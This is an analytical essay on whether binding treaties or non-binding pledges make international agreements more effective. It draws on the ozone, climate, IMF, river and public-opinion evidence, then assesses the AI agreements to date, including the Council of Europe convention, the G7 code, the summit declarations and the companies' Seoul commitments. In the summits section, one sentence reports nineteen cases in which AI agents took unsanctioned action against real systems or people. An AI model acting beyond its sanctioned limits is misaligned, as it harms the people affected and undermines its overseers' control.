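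One reason for this speed is an unusual rule about adjustments. If the parties cannot reach consensus, they can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote, with safeguards for rich and poor countries. The new schedule binds every party without further ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. A group of states could revise a nonbinding pledge just as quickly, but the stricter terms would not bind a reluctant member. The treaty's legal form therefore helped governments start with modest cuts and deepen them as they learned what was feasible.

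The protocol also made staying out costly. The ozone layer is a public good, but access to the market for CFCs and products containing them is a club good. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from most non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993, with further limits on products such as refrigerators. These restrictions seem to have influenced the decision of South Korea, a major exporter of cars and electronics, to join in 1992.

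China and India had large domestic markets and could more easily stay out. They insisted on financial help, and in 1990 the parties set up a fund to pay for poorer countries' switch to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The two countries used their veto power to obtain money and later deadlines rather than weaker cuts for everyone, so the payments allowed the agreement to gain members and become more demanding at the same time.

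Cheap substitutes probably mattered most. American officials estimated that the benefits of cutting CFCs, mainly fewer skin cancers, would greatly exceed the costs even if the United States acted alone. DuPont, the largest producer, decided in 1988 to phase out CFCs and invested in alternatives, which gave it reason to support strict rules for its competitors. This is close to the situation in Raustiala's explanation, except that the concentrated group that gained from the treaty emerged partly during the negotiations. The climate convention also led to a binding agreement, the Kyoto Protocol, but the attempt to deepen commitments failed without comparable substitutes or trade limits.

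The ozone treaties still needed verification. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical that countries had supposedly stopped producing, had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Stations that measured the air had detected the problem, which governments' reports had not revealed. China increased its inspections and prosecutions, and emissions fell again.

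The substitutes make it hard to say how deep the protocol was. If companies would have replaced CFCs anyway, the later deadlines required less than they appear to. But DuPont had largely stopped its research on alternatives in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it when an international agreement became more likely. Companies could expect binding limits to create a market for their new chemicals, which then made stricter limits easier to accept. A pledge might have encouraged some of the same investment, but companies would have had less reason to expect governments to keep their word.

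## What the evidence says about the effect of legal form

Bodansky notes that a proper test would vary only the legal form of an agreement and hold every other factor constant. Nobody can rerun the ozone negotiations, for example, to see what DuPont would have done under a nonbinding pledge instead of the Montreal Protocol. Researchers have tried for two decades to approximate this test, but Bodansky does not think they have a definitive answer.

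The effect of legal form is hard to measure, mainly because governments choose form and depth together. They tend to write treaties about subjects such as tariffs and missiles, where they fear cheating, and pledges about subjects such as forests, where some of them refuse to be bound. If treaties then change behavior more than pledges do, the reason may be the subject or the kind of state that joins. A treaty that started as a pledge, like the sulphur protocol, can also be credited with cuts that began under the pledge.

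### Ambition, participation and compliance

Bodansky's three factors help to separate the ways in which legal form might matter. Suppose that the parties to a climate agreement produce a share *p* of the world's emissions. They promise to cut their emissions by a fraction *a* below what they would otherwise have been, and they deliver a fraction *c* of that cut. The agreement then reduces world emissions by

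*E* = *a* × *p* × *c*.

If the parties to a hypothetical treaty produce 25 percent of world emissions, promise to cut their emissions by 10 percent and fully comply, world emissions fall by 2.5 percent. If the countries behind a pledge produce 80 percent of world emissions, promise a 5 percent cut and achieve 70 percent of it, world emissions fall by 2.8 percent, even though compliance is much worse.

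Bodansky points out that people who want binding agreements mostly talk about compliance. An agreement's effect also depends on its ambition and participation. If legal force raises the share of commitments that states fulfil from 70 to 90 percent, a treaty achieves less than a pledge when it lowers the product of ambition and participation by more than 22 percent.

The formula is only bookkeeping. The value of *a* depends on a baseline that nobody can observe, and the formula leaves out factories that move to countries with no targets.

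Climate change is the closest thing to a comparison on one problem, because governments have tried four different designs since 1992.

### The 1992 convention

The climate convention requires developed countries to adopt policies to limit emissions and to report on them, "with the aim of returning individually or jointly to their 1990 levels". This aim is not binding. At the time, the rich and former communist countries that accepted it produced well over half of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels.

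As a group, the countries achieved the aim, with emissions in 2000 about 3 percent below the 1990 level, but it is hard to find one that cut its emissions because of the aim. Emissions fell by more than a third in the former communist countries, where heavy industry had collapsed, and rose by about 8 percent in the rest. American emissions rose by about 14 percent. Germany and Britain made large cuts, helped by the closure of East German factories and British power stations' switch from coal to gas.

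The convention did better at attracting members. Nearly every state joined, and it gave them shared reporting rules and an annual conference that produced the three later agreements.

### Kyoto

At the first of these conferences, in 1995, governments agreed to negotiate a protocol but did not say whether its targets would be binding. Bodansky recounts in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* that a large majority called for binding targets in 1996. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol therefore says that developed countries "shall" ensure that their emissions do not exceed fixed amounts. The European Community accepted a cut of 8 percent from 1990 levels, averaged over 2008 to 2012, while Iceland could increase its emissions by 10 percent.

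The United States signed but never ratified. When the protocol took effect in 2005, its targets covered only about a quarter of world emissions.

Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that had targets and stayed in the Kyoto Protocol complied. Nine of them emitted more than their limits and covered the difference with credits from elsewhere. Many credits were available because Russia and Ukraine had accepted limits at their 1990 levels, far above what they were emitting by 1997. The treaty's depth was zero for those two countries because it required no cuts from them, and they could sell the surplus.

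Estimates of the Kyoto Protocol's effect on emissions differ. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012) compared countries with and without targets and concluded that a target reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7 percent. But the emissions caused by its consumption did not fall, because it imported more goods that had caused emissions where they were produced. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) compared each of several major emitters with a weighted mix of countries without targets that had followed a similar emissions path before Kyoto. They found hardly any evidence of a reduction.

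Kyoto's penalty for missing a target was weak. A country had to make up the shortfall, plus 30 percent, in the next period, so it could escape the penalty by refusing a target for that period. The penalties could become legally binding only through an amendment, which the parties never adopted. Canada avoided the penalty by withdrawing from the protocol. Kyoto is therefore a test of binding targets with weak enforcement, and it provides little evidence about what binding targets could achieve with trade measures like those in the Montreal Protocol.

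### Copenhagen

The 2009 Copenhagen conference produced a three-page political accord instead of the new treaty many people had expected, and because a few countries objected, the conference only "took note" of it. Under the accord, developed countries would "commit to implement" 2020 targets that they chose themselves, and developing countries would list the actions they planned to take. The word "commit" created no legal obligation, since the accord was not a treaty.

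Countries responsible for more than 80 percent of world emissions submitted pledges. The United States offered to cut its emissions by about 17 percent from 2005 levels. China, which had no target under Kyoto, said it would reduce emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 percent. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2010 that world emissions would reach about 56 billion tonnes in 2020 without the pledges and between 49 and 53 billion tonnes if countries kept them. Keeping the pledges would therefore cut emissions by roughly 5 to 13 percent, although the baseline is a forecast.

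Results were mixed. China announced that it had passed its target in 2017, three years early, though its economy had already been growing more efficient for decades. American emissions in 2019 were roughly 13 percent below the 2005 level, and the country reached its target only when the pandemic cut travel and industry in 2020. Japan had offered to cut emissions by 25 percent from 1990 levels if other large economies did enough. In 2013, after the Fukushima accident closed its nuclear power stations, it switched to a target that allowed a small increase over 1990, and it did not have to withdraw from any agreement to do so.

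Some countries had both binding and non-binding targets in the same years, which allows a rare comparison of the two. In December 2012 the Kyoto parties agreed on a second round of binding targets for 2013 to 2020. The European Union had pledged a 20 percent cut under the Copenhagen Accord, or 30 percent if others did more. It accepted 20 percent as its binding target and kept the higher offer conditional. Australia's binding target also matched the lowest figure it had pledged. For these parties, legal force did not change the size of the firm commitment.

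Legal form had a much larger effect on participation. Japan, Russia and New Zealand had pledged cuts for 2020 but refused binding targets for the same period, and the Kyoto Protocol's second round covered less than 15 percent of world emissions. The round needed 144 ratifications, so it did not take effect until 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it was supposed to govern.

Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of legal form. EU law already required the 20 percent cut, so an international obligation to do the same added little risk. A government without such a law might have lowered its target before agreeing to make it binding. Russia and Japan complained that a treaty without American or Chinese targets was unfair, so they might have accepted a binding agreement that covered everyone.

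### Paris

The 2015 Paris Agreement combines binding procedures with targets that countries choose for themselves. Each party must "prepare, communicate and maintain" targets that it "intends to achieve". It must submit a new target every five years, explain it, and report regularly on its emissions and progress. Parties must also pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving the objectives" of their targets.

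Bodansky argued in 2016 that this last clause does not oblige any individual country to carry out or achieve its target. It requires countries to "pursue" measures, and the word "aim" comes from the 1992 convention, where lawyers generally think it created no duty. The clause also refers to "parties" together rather than "each party", and to the objectives of the targets rather than their content.

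The weak wording resulted from a dispute over legal force. The European Union wanted countries to have a duty to implement their targets. It did not ask for a duty to achieve them, because the United States, China and India had already rejected that. The American negotiators thought a duty to implement was nearly as bad. They wanted an agreement that President Obama could join without asking the Senate, so its obligations had to be procedural, repeat what the Senate had accepted in 1992 or match existing American law. On the last day, the final text said that developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide emissions targets. The Americans insisted that this was an error, and the word was changed to "should".

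This is good evidence that governments take legal form seriously and that some will weaken a provision's wording rather than accept it as an obligation. It is weaker evidence that they would have promised smaller cuts if their targets had been binding. The United States kept its target of 26 to 28 percent below 2005 levels by 2025 and refused only to be legally bound by it. Bodansky reports the American argument that binding targets would have made countries offer less, but the Paris negotiations were not a test of this, because no country had to choose a target under both binding and non-binding rules.

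The binding procedures fit the idea that states accept obligations they are sure they can meet, since any government can submit a document. A decision adopted with the agreement says that parties "shall submit" new targets at least nine months before the relevant conference, and Bodansky concluded that this deadline would become legally binding once the agreement took effect. But fewer than twenty of the 195 parties met the 10 February deadline for the November 2025 conference, and the others faced no penalty. Most large emitters had announced a new target by the time the conference opened, so the obligation may still have had some influence.

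### Whether Paris paid too much for participation

Before the American withdrawal in 2026, parties to the Paris Agreement produced more than 95 percent of world emissions. Critics think governments got this participation by giving up effectiveness. Robert Keohane and Michael Oppenheimer warned in 2016 that many governments would be tempted to use the agreement's vagueness, and the discretion it gave them, to do less. In 2015 David MacKay and three economists had made a related objection. If each country chooses its own target, they argued, no country's effort depends on anyone else's, so doing more at home does not lead others to do more. They preferred a common commitment, such as a minimum price for carbon, which each country would accept on condition that the others did too.

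The targets fall well short of the agreement's goals, which are to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. In November 2025 UNEP estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if countries fully met their targets, and by 2.8°C under the policies they had adopted. World emissions were still rising in 2024. But UNEP's projections at the time of the Paris conference were higher, at 3 to 3.5°C. Much of the improvement must come from cheaper solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, which people would have bought under any agreement, although national targets probably encouraged some of the early demand.

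The critics are right that self-chosen targets give countries little to bargain with. But how much Paris lost by being flexible depends on what governments could have agreed on instead. They could not have agreed in 2015 on binding targets for every large emitter. A smaller group might have agreed to deeper cuts. Under the formula, a group that produced a third of world emissions would need an extra percentage cut about three times as large as the one Paris caused among nearly all countries to reduce world emissions by the same amount.

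### The 2025 advisory opinion and the American exits

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice issued a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change, requested by the UN General Assembly, that left governments less discretion than many had assumed. It held that parties to the Paris Agreement must act with due diligence when setting their targets. Each new target must be more demanding than the last and reflect the country's highest possible ambition, and the targets together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

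The Court also held that each party must take measures reasonably capable of achieving its target. This is a duty of conduct, so a country breaks the agreement if it ignores its target, but not if it makes a serious effort and falls short. The Court's reading is stricter than Bodansky's in 2016.

An advisory opinion is not binding, and the Court did not say how large any country's cut should be. Because the standard applies to all targets together, it would be hard to prove that any one target was too low. Still, national courts can draw on the opinion, and some were already willing to require more than governments had agreed to. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the Netherlands cut emissions by at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by 2020. It relied on a human rights treaty and used non-binding climate decisions to help interpret that treaty.

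The opinion supports both sides of the argument about legal form. Because the Paris Agreement is a treaty, judges could find duties in it that its parties had not spelled out, and obligations that looked shallow in 2015 may turn out to be deeper. But this also gives governments more reason to fear vague treaty language next time. The opinion came too late to change most 2035 targets, which governments had been preparing for months or years.

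The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 after a change of president, and left again on 27 January 2026. That month President Trump also ordered its withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate convention. The convention requires a year's notice, so the United States remained a party through 2026. Only parties to the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention before rejoining the agreement. American lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's consent from 1992 would still be enough to rejoin the convention.

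Because the Paris Agreement's emissions targets are not binding, one president could bring the United States into it without the Senate's approval, but the next could also withdraw without that approval. According to the International Court of Justice, a state that leaves still has some obligations, because customary international law requires every state to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. This is unlikely to influence the current American government.

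| | Commitment on emissions | Share of world emissions | Result | Exits and revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention (1992) | Aim of returning to 1990 levels | Developed countries, with well over half of fossil carbon dioxide in 1990 | Met as a group because of the communist collapse | US withdrawal ordered in 2026 |
| Kyoto (1997) | Binding national limits | About a quarter | Full compliance, with disputed effects | US never ratified; Canada left |
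| Copenhagen (2009) | Self-chosen pledges | More than 80% | Some pledges met, others missed or met because of the pandemic | Japan weakened its pledge |
| Paris (2015) | Binding procedures, self-chosen targets | More than 95% until 2026 | Lower projected warming, but emissions still rising in 2024 | US left twice |

Dropping binding targets can explain only part of the growth in coverage from Kyoto to Paris. China and India had no Kyoto targets because governments had decided in 1995 that the protocol would not create new commitments for developing countries. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound the United States without also setting commitments for developing countries. Binding form clearly made it harder for the United States to join, but we cannot tell from this history whether it would have accepted a binding treaty that covered China.

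### Treaties that seem to work

In a much broader 2022 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Steven Hoffman and colleagues collected 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries and combined the results of the 82 that used stronger methods. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall.

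For those other subjects, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only feature that negotiators can choose that was associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency had no such association. This raises doubts about the Paris Agreement, because American and European negotiators expected transparency to achieve much of what binding targets would have achieved.

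Poirier and Hoffman conclude in a summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, that future treaties on subjects other than trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. That goes beyond the evidence, because governments that already intend to comply may be more willing to accept enforcement. Also, to combine studies of child labour with studies of pollution, Hoffman and colleagues divided each estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. The resulting scores reflect whether researchers could detect an effect more than how large it was. A 2-point improvement with a standard error of 0.5 scores 4, while a 10-point improvement with a standard error of 5 scores only 2.

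Studies that measured a treaty's effect from the date of signing found larger effects than those that measured it from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may change governments' behaviour more than the later legal steps do. If so, a non-binding pledge might achieve some of the same result, because it also involves negotiation and a public ceremony. But governments that expect to be bound may start to comply early, in which case the expectation of being bound caused the change.

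They also found weaker effects for treaties negotiated among larger groups of countries, and suggest that negotiators may have had to soften the terms to reach consensus. This fits the argument about veto power, though large groups also tend to take on harder problems.

The meta-analysis did not include pledges, so it cannot show whether the same governments would have done better or worse without a legal obligation. A disappointing record for human rights treaties is therefore not evidence that human rights declarations work.

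### The dispute over currency rules

A scholarly debate about the International Monetary Fund (IMF) comes closer to isolating the effect of a legal commitment. Members can accept Article VIII of the IMF's charter, which obliges them not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. A country can avoid such restrictions without accepting the article, so researchers can compare the same conduct with and without a legal obligation. A country cannot formally withdraw its acceptance, and the IMF does not directly reward countries for accepting.

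In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26 percent of the years observed, compared with 76 percent for countries that had not. In 2000, Beth Simmons adjusted for economic conditions and other measurable differences and estimated that acceptance lowered the chance of restrictions by up to 27 percentage points.

Von Stein (2005) made the main challenge to this estimate in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*. She compared the problem to a medical trial in which patients decide whether to take the drug. Countries that later accepted the article began to change about four years before doing so, when the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent. After she controlled for other factors, their conduct in those four years was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries already bound. The IMF encouraged this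 early change, since it usually urged members to accept the article only after they had removed most of their restrictions.

Von Stein then used a statistical model to estimate the influence of unmeasured factors, such as a government's commitment to open markets. She concluded that the legal obligation itself had little effect.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both select willing governments and hold them to their promises later. A government that plans to accept a rule has good reason to check first whether it can comply, so changes before acceptance may be an effect of the treaty. Simmons and Hopkins also found that one variable in von Stein's model predicted almost perfectly which countries had accepted the article, which makes the model's estimates unreliable. When they kept her other choices but assumed that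 unmeasured factors had no influence, the estimated effect rose only slightly, from 13 to 16 points for countries one year past their last restriction. Most of the gap between the two sides' estimates came from other decisions, especially how each accounted for the time since a country last imposed restrictions.

For their own estimate, Simmons and Hopkins paired countries that had accepted the article with similar ones that had not. The countries in each pair had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and resembled each other in income, currency reserves, GATT membership and openness to foreign capital. Simmons and Hopkins found good matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 acceptances. In the year after acceptance, the bound countries were 24 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than their matches, though the plausible range was wide, from 4 to 43 points.

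On balance, the evidence suggests that the legal obligation has some real effect. Matching cannot rule out a hidden difference between the two groups, but it would have to be a difference that did not show up in four years of earlier behaviour. The result also compares a legal obligation with no commitment, so it does not isolate the effect of legal form. A finance minister who had publicly pledged to keep payments free might also have hesitated to break that promise, and currency markets could have punished either breach.

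### Binding and non-binding agreements on rivers

*Do Binding Beat Nonbinding Agreements?* (Köppel and Sprinz, 2019) directly compares 15 binding and 9 non-binding agreements on the water quality of European rivers that flow from one country into another. These rivers suit the comparison because the basic conflict is always the same. The upstream country pays to clean the water, and the downstream country gets much of the benefit.

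They measured pollution by the amount of oxygen microbes use when breaking down organic waste, which comes mostly from sewage and industry. They tracked it at stations near borders from 1990 to 2007 and compared changes on rivers with and without agreements, allowing for income, population, trade, democracy and EU membership. In their main analysis, a binding agreement was associated with roughly a quarter less of this pollution. Non-binding agreements had no detectable effect.

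This is the strongest statistical evidence in favour of binding form, but the advantage may not come from legal force alone. When Köppel and Sprinz separated agreements by their other features, the largest improvement came with binding agreements that were also precise and gave outside bodies a role in monitoring or disputes. Their measure of precision included the depth of the obligations, so part of that advantage may come from more demanding obligations. All the binding agreements in this stronger group were on the Danube, so it is hard to separate the effect of their design from the history of one river. When Köppel and Sprinz added a measure of wastewater treatment plants, the result for this group reversed, though they also lost nearly half their data. EU rules on sewage were also spreading in these years, and a simple record of EU membership captures them only roughly.

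The earlier studies that Köppel and Sprinz review disagree about the effect of legal form. One large comparison of environmental regimes found that compliance was at best slightly higher where rules were binding, while non-binding rules did better at solving the environmental problem. Case studies of other agreements also found that non-binding ones could do at least as well as binding ones. The studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. For example, a pledge may change government policy without producing cleaner water for many years.

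Non-binding form does not guarantee success. In 2010 the World Health Organization adopted a code under which rich countries should not recruit health workers from countries that are short of them. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports on interviews with people involved in the issue in four rich countries, held eleven months later and again after four years. Most of them said the code had led to no significant change in policy or regulation. But the organisation's tobacco treaty of 2003 also has a disputed record. In 2019 Hoffman and colleagues found that world cigarette consumption had not fallen any faster after governments adopted it.

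### Whether voters care about legal obligation

Because researchers cannot assign treaties to countries at random, some randomly vary what they tell people about the law instead. In 2008 Michael Tomz asked Americans whether their country should stop trading with Burma because of its human rights record. Support for ending trade was lower among those told that it would violate international law. *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture* (Wallace 2013) reports a similar experiment on interrogation, in which Americans who read that torture would break their country's legal commitments were about 6 percentage points less likely to support it.

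Most American experiments have found shifts of 4 to 20 points towards compliance, according to Chilton and Linos's review, *Preferences and Compliance with International Law*. Men and women responded similarly, as did people with more and less education. Results elsewhere are more mixed. In one study, Indians and Australians reacted much as Americans did, but some research in Israel and Turkey, where international law is a heated political subject, found a backlash.

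These experiments solve the selection problem by randomly assigning who hears about the law. But most of them compare people who hear that a policy breaks international law with people who don't, rather than comparing a treaty with a pledge. Chilton and Linos report that non-binding international norms, such as recommendations from the United Nations, also have sizeable effects on opinion.

In an experiment on solitary confinement in American prisons, reminding people of the country's treaty commitments changed their views, while general appeals to human rights did not. An experiment in Japan covered whaling, capital punishment, hate speech and the law that makes married couples share a surname. Telling people that Japan had a legal obligation changed their views more than telling them what most other countries did. So legal obligation seems to add something to a general sense of what is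 right or normal. But a non-binding pledge is also a promise, and neither experiment tested how people would react if their government broke one.

A shift in public opinion may not change policy. Few voters choose a candidate because of a treaty, and outside the experiments, news of a breach comes with politicians arguing that there was no breach or that it was justified. The experiments may also understate the effect on topics such as torture, since many people in the comparison group already know that it is illegal. Bodansky noticed at informal meetings before the Paris conference that some negotiators wanted legal obligations partly because they would make the result easier to present as a success. The experiments suggest that these negotiators were right about the public, at least in some countries.

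## AI agreements already made

Governments have concluded one treaty specifically about AI and made many pledges. If fear of breach makes treaties shallow, this treaty should commit governments to less than the pledges do. It does commit them to little, but so do most of the pledges. The most demanding promises about advanced AI have come from companies rather than states.

### What the Council of Europe convention requires

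The Council of Europe (2024) convention, opened for signature in Vilnius, sets out seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Each party "shall adopt or maintain" measures that serve most of these principles, a phrase that appears in more than a dozen of the convention's obligations. This is a legal duty, but a government that considers its existing laws adequate can fulfil it by keeping them. The article on safe innovation is weaker because it only calls on parties to enable supervised testing environments.

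Article 16, on risk, is more specific about procedure. Parties must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must apply throughout a system's life and include monitoring and documentation, but testing before first use is required only "where appropriate". Each party must also assess whether any uses need a ban or moratorium. The article doesn't define an unacceptable level of risk, so a party that considers a ban and decides against it has complied.

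Each party must report to a conference of the parties on what it has done about public authorities and private companies, first within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations, but the convention has no court, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. The convention is stricter about domestic oversight, requiring each party to have at least one independent body with the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance. For a small state with no AI regulator, this obligation may require more change than any other in the convention.

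A party can leave the convention on little more than three months' notice. Making it stricter is much harder, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. Under the Montreal Protocol, two-thirds of the parties could tighten the schedule for everyone. Governments that want stricter AI rules could write a separate protocol, but it would bind only those that joined.

### How companies and national security became optional

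The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can either apply the convention's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare which option it has chosen, and can change its declaration at any time.

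Three parties or signatories had made such declarations by late October 2026, according to the Dutch government's register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to companies, while Ukraine will take other measures. The European Union will apply them through its AI Act, which it had adopted before it signed the convention, so the convention's depth on this point was about zero for the EU.

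The convention's rule on companies was a compromise between governments that wanted different defaults. Eleven non-member states took part in the negotiations, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, according to Alain Berset, the Council of Europe's secretary general. The United States wanted the convention to cover only public bodies unless a party opted to include companies. The European Commission, which was negotiating the AI Act at the same time, wanted companies covered. The Council of Europe (2023) published a draft in December 2023 after two of three readings, with every provision still open to objection. In March 2024 negotiators settled on a text that gives every party some duty regarding companies but lets each party decide what that duty means in practice.

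The United States is not a member of the Council of Europe, so it had no formal power to block the Council's AI convention. But the treaty would have achieved much less without the country that is home to most of the leading AI developers, so the United States had a veto in practice. It signed on the first day but has not ratified. It also signed the Kyoto Protocol and never ratified it, but this time the other governments weakened the terms before it signed.

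National security was less divisive, because many European governments also wanted to keep it out of the convention. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention also excludes national defence, which probably owed little to bargaining, since the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 already puts defence outside the organisation's remit. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues more generally that the convention's scope reflects the organisation in which governments negotiated it.

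The convention forbids reservations, except under one clause for federal states. States have less need for reservations because the articles themselves let every party choose how to treat companies and leave out national security.

### Signed by 21, ratified by one

In late October 2026 the register still listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The convention still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Once it has them, three months must pass, and it takes effect on the first day of the following month. Even if four governments had ratified before the end of October, the convention could not have taken effect before February 2027, so it was not in force in December 2026.

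Fifteen of the signatories are Council of Europe members outside the EU, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The others are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No African state took part in the negotiations.

Two years is not unusually slow for a convention of this kind, although one that requires so little should be easy to ratify. Some governments may want to pass domestic laws first, as countries did before accepting the IMF's currency rules. Others may see little reason to spend parliamentary time on the treaty.

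### Does it cover the most advanced models?

General-purpose AI means models that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as those behind chatbots. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the convention and the rules of twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer. It found that the convention contains no obligation aimed at general-purpose AI. The convention does not mention loss of control over AI systems or help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and its Article 16 deals with AI systems in general. The eight jurisdictions in the sample that negotiated or signed the convention therefore took on no duty specific to general-purpose models.

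Defenders of the convention can reply that it covers general-purpose AI without naming it, because it defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content or decisions. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026) describes the convention as technology-neutral. In the same way, a law against fraud does not have to list every device a fraudster might use. The convention's preamble also anticipates further instruments on specific issues.

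This answer is fair for harms that occur when someone uses a model, such as discrimination in hiring, but less convincing for risks that arise earlier. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If a company trained a model with dangerous capabilities and kept it in the laboratory, it would therefore be hard to show that the convention required its government to do anything. Parties must exchange information about risks that come up in research, but only "as appropriate".

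### The OECD and UNESCO recommendations

In 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted the first intergovernmental recommendation on AI. It calls for AI that is fair, transparent, secure and accountable. Golpayegani and colleagues report that all 38 members and eight other states have adopted it. It commits them politically to make their best efforts. It is difficult to name anything a government did because of it. The closest example is sharing information about national policies, which the OECD collects in a public database, but most governments were happy to publicize their policies anyway.

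The recommendation has still influenced binding law. In 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system, and the Council of Europe's negotiators adopted the new wording almost unchanged. The AI Act's definition is also very close to it. As Boyle observed about shipping standards, a non-binding text can supply the content of a binding rule. But a definition only settles what to regulate, which is much easier to agree on than what to forbid.

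UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021, with the support of 193 countries. It says that governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, which is more demanding than anything in the Council of Europe convention. Complying would have been an enormous change for China, which joined the consensus but kept its network of surveillance cameras, the largest in the world.

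A critic of pledges would predict this. A government that expects no consequences can accept almost any wording, so its promise is no evidence of what it will do.

UNESCO's constitution legally requires members to submit each recommendation to their competent authorities within a year, though members do not have to follow it. UNESCO has also helped dozens of countries assess whether their laws and institutions are ready for AI. This may be its most useful result, particularly for governments with few specialists of their own, though an assessment does not oblige anyone to act on it.

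### The G7 code and its reporting scheme

According to Schwab and colleagues, the G7's October 2023 code of conduct was the first multilateral instrument to single out AI systems by capability. Its eleven actions include testing, reporting incidents, protecting models from theft and helping users identify AI-generated content. These actions are considerably more specific than Article 16.

The G7 governments also backed the convention, which opened for signature less than a year after they issued the code. Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States signed it themselves, and France, Germany and Italy are covered by the EU's signature. The theory requires comparing a pledge and a treaty made by the same states about the same technology. The code and the convention come fairly close to that, and the code, which is the pledge, is more demanding.

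But the code requires little of the governments that issued it. It is addressed to companies, so a G7 government whose companies ignore it has broken no promise. The governments could ask for a lot because the companies would have to do the work. Downs and colleagues define depth as what an agreement requires of states, and by that measure the code is shallower than the convention.

The code was not very deep for the leading companies either, because seven American developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models internally and externally before release and publish reports on what the models could do. The clearest addition to those promises came in February 2025, when the OECD opened a scheme in which developers answer a common set of questions about how they follow the code. The OECD published the first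 twenty sets of answers that April.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, along with several companies that do not build frontier models, but no Chinese developer did. The OECD does not check whether the answers are true, and a company that reports doing very little faces no penalty. The scheme makes companies' practices easier to compare, but that is a much weaker form of review than putting observers on tuna boats.

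### From Bletchley to New Delhi

A series of international summits has produced declarations on AI, all non-binding. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also agreed to support shared research on its safety.

They kept this commitment. A group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has published a series of international reports on AI risks, and the United Nations has since set up a scientific panel. At the summit, Britain announced a public institute for testing advanced models, and several other governments founded similar bodies. The British institute is still active, and Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 it disclosed nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real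 systems or people. But Britain had created the institute's predecessor months before the summit, so the declaration was only partly responsible for the institute.

The most precise promise came in Seoul in May 2024, when ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work to identify thresholds at which the risks from frontier AI would be severe without adequate safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. China did not join. When leaders met in Paris in February 2025, they had no agreed thresholds, and the French government had moved the focus towards investment and public benefits.

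About sixty countries, including China and India, signed the Paris statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The statement was not binding and required almost nothing, so fear of breaching it cannot explain their refusal. The American government disliked what the statement stood for, and Britain complained that it did not deal with hard questions about security. In February 2026, more than eighty countries, this time including the United States and Britain as well as China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that emphasised wider access to AI and voluntary cooperation.

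Participation roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the subject moved away from the dangers of frontier models. Hosts chose different themes for their own reasons, so this was not simply a trade of depth for participation. But the agreements became vaguer even though they were non-binding.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

The day before the ministers issued their statement in Seoul, sixteen companies made promises that went further than any of the summit declarations. The companies included the main American developers, Mistral of France, and Zhipu of China, and four more companies joined later. These were promises by firms to the public and to the British and South Korean governments, so they are neither treaties nor pledges between states.

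Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting out what level of severe risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. It also promised not to develop or deploy any model it could not keep below that level. No government has made a comparable promise on behalf of its developers.

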